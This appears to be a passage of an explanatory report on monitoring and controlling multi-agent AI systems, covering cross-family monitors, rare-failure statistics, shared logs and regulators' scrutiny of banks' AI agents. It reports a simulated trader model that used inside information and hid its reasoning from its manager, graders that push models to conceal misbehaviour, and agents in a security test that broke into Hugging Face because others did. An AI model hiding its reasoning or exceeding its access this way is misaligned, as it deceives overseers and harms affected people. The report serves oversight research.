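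AI systems may also behave differently because someone is watching. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports on a speech in which Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, described a simulation where a model acting as a trader used inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. Anderson argues that if developers simply add an AI grader to penalise bad behaviour during training, models will be under pressure to hide it. A clean record from that grader would then be weak evidence of good conduct. An operator can reduce this problem by keeping some measurements out of training and rewards.

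Anderson also advises using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10 percent of situations. If a monitor from another family has unrelated faults and overlooks 10 percent of the bad behaviour, bad behaviour goes unnoticed in only 1 percent of situations. A copy of the same model could overlook all of it. Anderson says monitors are usually different models already, but seldom from different families. In practice, the two models will probably share some faults.

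### Rare events and partial views

Even if no system reacts to the monitor, rare failures leave little data. After n independent trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, since a rate that high would produce no failures 5 percent of the time. If a hospital channel works for 1,000 nights in a row, serious failures could still happen about once a year. To show that they happen less than once in ten years, the hospital would need about 30 years of nights without one, all with the same devices and software.

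Data from other fields may not fill the gap. Darius and colleagues argue that the events behind systemic risks depend on the field. They think a financial collapse probably involves a pattern of interaction found nowhere else, but they see similarities between pandemics and the spread of computer viruses. Anyone who applies a failure rate from one field to another therefore has to show that the two have a similar structure, not only that both involve many interacting agents.

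The people who run the systems may also see only part of what is happening. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that when agents belong to different users and organisations, perhaps nobody has access to the state of the whole system.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation controls all the agents, as when a company runs its own claims-processing system; several organisations share a platform with agreed rules; or agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. A company can compare all the logs in its own system and stop every agent. On a shared platform, it needs the other members' agreement to do this, and on the open internet it may not know who runs the other agents.

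This affects hard limits as well as alarms. A stock exchange can stop trading because every order passes through it, but there is no equivalent way to stop thousands of agents that buy from different websites.

### New baselines, recorded forecasts and shared logs

Evaluators can measure a system again whenever a model changes. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that changes in how agents behave together should also trigger new tests, even if each agent seems unchanged on its own. The paper suggests recording lost messages, conflicting instructions and handovers that take too long, as well as changes in the agents' tools, memory and workload.

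New baselines take time to collect. An operator needs about 480 independent rounds to measure an overload rate of about 26 percent with a standard error of 2 percentage points. That takes 48 seconds at ten rounds a second and 16 months at one round a day. Measuring again after every release is practical on a radio channel, but not in a slow market unless the operator can run the new models in a faster simulation.

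Forecasts are also more trustworthy when researchers record them before the event, as Magistrali and Shani did, because nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. The two researchers predicted a range for the average dismissal rate after recovery from attacks. The average returned to that range whether they replaced the attackers, made them honest or removed them.

But they also counted how often a group was "captured", meaning at least three quarters of the honest agents chose to dismiss the alert for three rounds in a row. In all four runs where the researchers removed the attackers, the group escaped capture and later fell back into it. An operator with a correct forecast of the average would therefore not have known whether to expect further captures, and would have needed to forecast capture itself.

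Nobody sees the whole system, but sharing data could help. Hammond and colleagues recommend identifiers for individual agents and maps of which models, data and services depend on one another. They expect companies to develop communication standards, which make agents more useful, but to invest too little in incident reporting and monitoring. Governments might need to support that work. Developers could also test their agents together, though Hammond and colleagues warn that commercial secrecy may hinder this.

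A forecaster needs to know how the agents respond as well as how they are connected. Baumann and Starnini found that the shape of a network alone doesn't determine how wrong a forecast will be if it ignores how many contacts each agent has.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a more complete, layered system. Automated overseers would watch transactions and flag unusual ones. Other programs could then freeze an agent or hold a transaction while they gathered evidence, and human experts would review only the most difficult cases. Tamper-proof records and persistent agent identifiers would let investigators reconstruct what happened. The system combines baseline alarms with hard limits, and automated action makes sense because people can't react within fractions of a second. But it is still a design, and they recommend trying it in small, supervised pilot programmes first.

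To protect users' privacy, Tomašev and colleagues also suggest cryptographic methods that would make it hard for observers to link an agent's activities over time. These methods conflict with another part of the design, because anyone measuring whether agents' actions are correlated needs those links. An operator could perhaps give full records to a supervisor and only limited information to competitors, but users would then have to trust the supervisor.

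### What developers and supervisors were doing in 2026

Developers still publish very little that an outside observer could use as a baseline. In August 2026, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, found almost no multi-agent evaluations in system cards. He adds that tests of a single agent can't show how a larger group would develop, even if they reveal a bad tendency.

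In his main example, OpenAI agents coordinated during a security test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Some of them reasoned that they should continue because other agents were doing the same. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for these tests, so the incident shows that such groups can form but is little evidence of how well monitoring would have worked.

Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have started asking banks more detailed questions about what limits they place on AI agents, how they monitor and audit them, and how they can shut them down. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Limits, shutdown procedures and recovery plans are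 useful even without a forecast of how the agents will interact.

These questions go to individual banks, but some risks arise only between them. The Brussels Times reports Lagarde's warning that AI is testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions. Firms that rely on similar models could all react to a shock in the same way and make price movements larger. Each bank could then give satisfactory answers about its own agents while the market became more fragile.

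Supervisors may still have time to collect a baseline. In a survey that Lagarde cited, only 5 percent of asset managers said they gave AI full or partial autonomy over investment recommendations or trades. But that baseline would describe a market with few autonomous AI agents, so supervisors would have to update it as more managers used them.

Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reports that supervisors are also using AI to monitor financial exposures and communications. Anderson advises supervisors to use a different model family from the one they are monitoring, but they may have few to choose from because, as Lagarde noted, Europe depends on a small number of advanced models.
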